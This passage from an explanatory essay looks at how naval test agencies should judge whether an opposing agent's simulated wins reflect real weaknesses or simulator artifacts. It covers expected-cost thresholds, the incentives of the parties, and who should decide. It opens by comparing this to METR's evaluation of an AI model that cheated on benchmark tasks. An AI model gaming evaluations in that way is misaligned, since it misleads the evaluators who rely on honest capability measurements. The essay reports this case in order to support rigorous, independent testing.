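The comparison has limits, because METR was measuring the system that cheated, whereas in the harbour red cheats and the navy is measuring blue. Still, counting cheating as failure gives the more reassuring answer in both cases, since it makes the AI model look less capable and the patrol boat look safer. METR published all three estimates and also looked beyond the disputed tasks to other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The navy can similarly use live trials and human crews to judge the patrol boat while it repairs the simulator.

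### The cost of each error

If the navy treats an artifact as a real weakness, it pays for a remedy that it doesn't need. If it dismisses a real weakness as an artifact, an enemy may exploit it. Suppose a better radar filter against the ferry attack costs 2 million, and ignoring a real weakness costs 20 million on average, after allowing for the chance that no enemy ever uses it. If p is the probability that the weakness is real, ignoring it has an expected cost of 20p million. That is lower than the cost of the remedy only if

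20p < 2, or p < 10%.

To justify dismissing the attack, the navy therefore has to be more than 90% sure that it is an artifact. A failed check may not be enough. In the earlier example of two simulators with many shared components, a failure in the second raised the probability that a tactic was an artifact from 50% to only 73%.

The threshold depends on the costs. If the attack could also kill a crew and the navy puts the average cost of ignoring it at 200 million, the threshold falls to 1%. If the remedy makes the patrol boat worse at its other work, the threshold rises. Suppose guarding against an imaginary ferry attack would do 3 million in harm because the boat would spend time watching ferries. The remedy's expected cost is then 2 + 3(1 − p) million, and the navy should dismiss the attack if p is below about 22%.

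The navy can test whether the weakness is real before deciding whether to buy the filter. Suppose it can tow a boat behind the ferry for 200,000 and that seeing whether the radar loses the boat settles the question. It then buys the filter only if the weakness is real, so the expected cost is 0.2 + 2p million, where p is the probability that it is real. At a probability of 30%, this is 0.8 million, compared with 2 million for buying the filter now and 6 million for ignoring the attack. Testing is the cheapest option whenever p is between about 1% and 90%. Real tests are less conclusive, which narrows this range, but a finding of "undetermined" should still usually lead to a measurement.

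The report should give the probability that a win is real separately from the consequences of misjudging it, because the tester has evidence about the probability, while the buyer or commander is usually better placed to judge the consequences. The tester and the buyer or commander should agree on the threshold before the official runs, so that no one can raise it after learning that an embarrassing win has a 15% chance of being real.

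### Who should decide

Blue's developers have an incentive to call the opponent's win a simulator artifact, since accepting it could lead to a redesign, a delay or the loss of a contract. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which two officials say that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which autonomous systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. This policy could reward honest testing, but it may also give a company more to lose from each recorded defeat.

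Other participants have incentives too. Red's developers may defend a doubtful win because it makes their agent look clever, and the simulator's owner may blame blue rather than admit a fault in the simulator. Even an independent tester may favour whichever verdict takes less work before a deadline. The red commander in Millennium Challenge 2002 said that the controllers worked out how many ships blue needed to continue and set its losses to match.

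A tester who examines only red's wins can also bias the result unintentionally, because the score is then corrected for faults that help red but not for those that help blue. In the harbour case, the tester could examine a random 30 of blue's 120 wins. If five of those depend on artifacts, about 20 of the 120 probably do. The reviewers should apply the same standard to both sides and, where possible, classify the runs before they learn how doing so will affect the score.

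No single group has the knowledge to make every decision. The simulator's engineers can best establish whether the simulated breakwater has a gap that the real one lacks. Intelligence analysts can judge whether an adversary could carry out the strategy, and in the United States the Defense Intelligence Agency already validates models of foreign forces. Blue's developers should supply evidence about their system but should have no vote on the classification. The operational test agency should make the final classification and record any disagreement, since it already decides whether to accredit the simulation. A win should stay undetermined until someone has identified the fault and shown that red needs it, or has shown that a real adversary could use the strategy. As Richard and colleagues point out, an authority outside the test organisation usually decides whether to deploy the system despite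 a known or possible weakness.

The test agency also needs access to the simulator and freedom to report what it finds. Manual 5000.102 says contracts should give the government access to contractors' simulation tools, results and validation reports. The 2025 guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulations, which would keep a contractor from controlling both the system and the test.

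METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a contract can limit what an evaluator may publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and that its conclusions did not change. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A contractor with similar rights over a military simulator could keep an unwelcome finding from the people who decide whether to buy its product.

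Secrecy can also limit outside checks. Manual 5000.102 requires testers to protect reports that reveal weaknesses an adversary could exploit. This is reasonable, but it leaves few people able to question a classification. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon was ending public reports on weapons testing and cutting its independent testing office. The Pentagon said the cuts would save money, while critics warned that they could lead to costly mistakes. If fewer outsiders can examine the results, it matters more that the officials who approve a system receive the disputed runs and any dissenting opinions along with the final win rate.

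Somebody also needs to follow up undetermined wins. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility for uncertainty that testing can't remove, and defining when the evidence expires. For the ferry attack, the navy could assign a named radar engineer to measure the wake before the patrol boat enters service. It could also require a new measurement whenever the radar's software changes or a larger ferry takes over the route.
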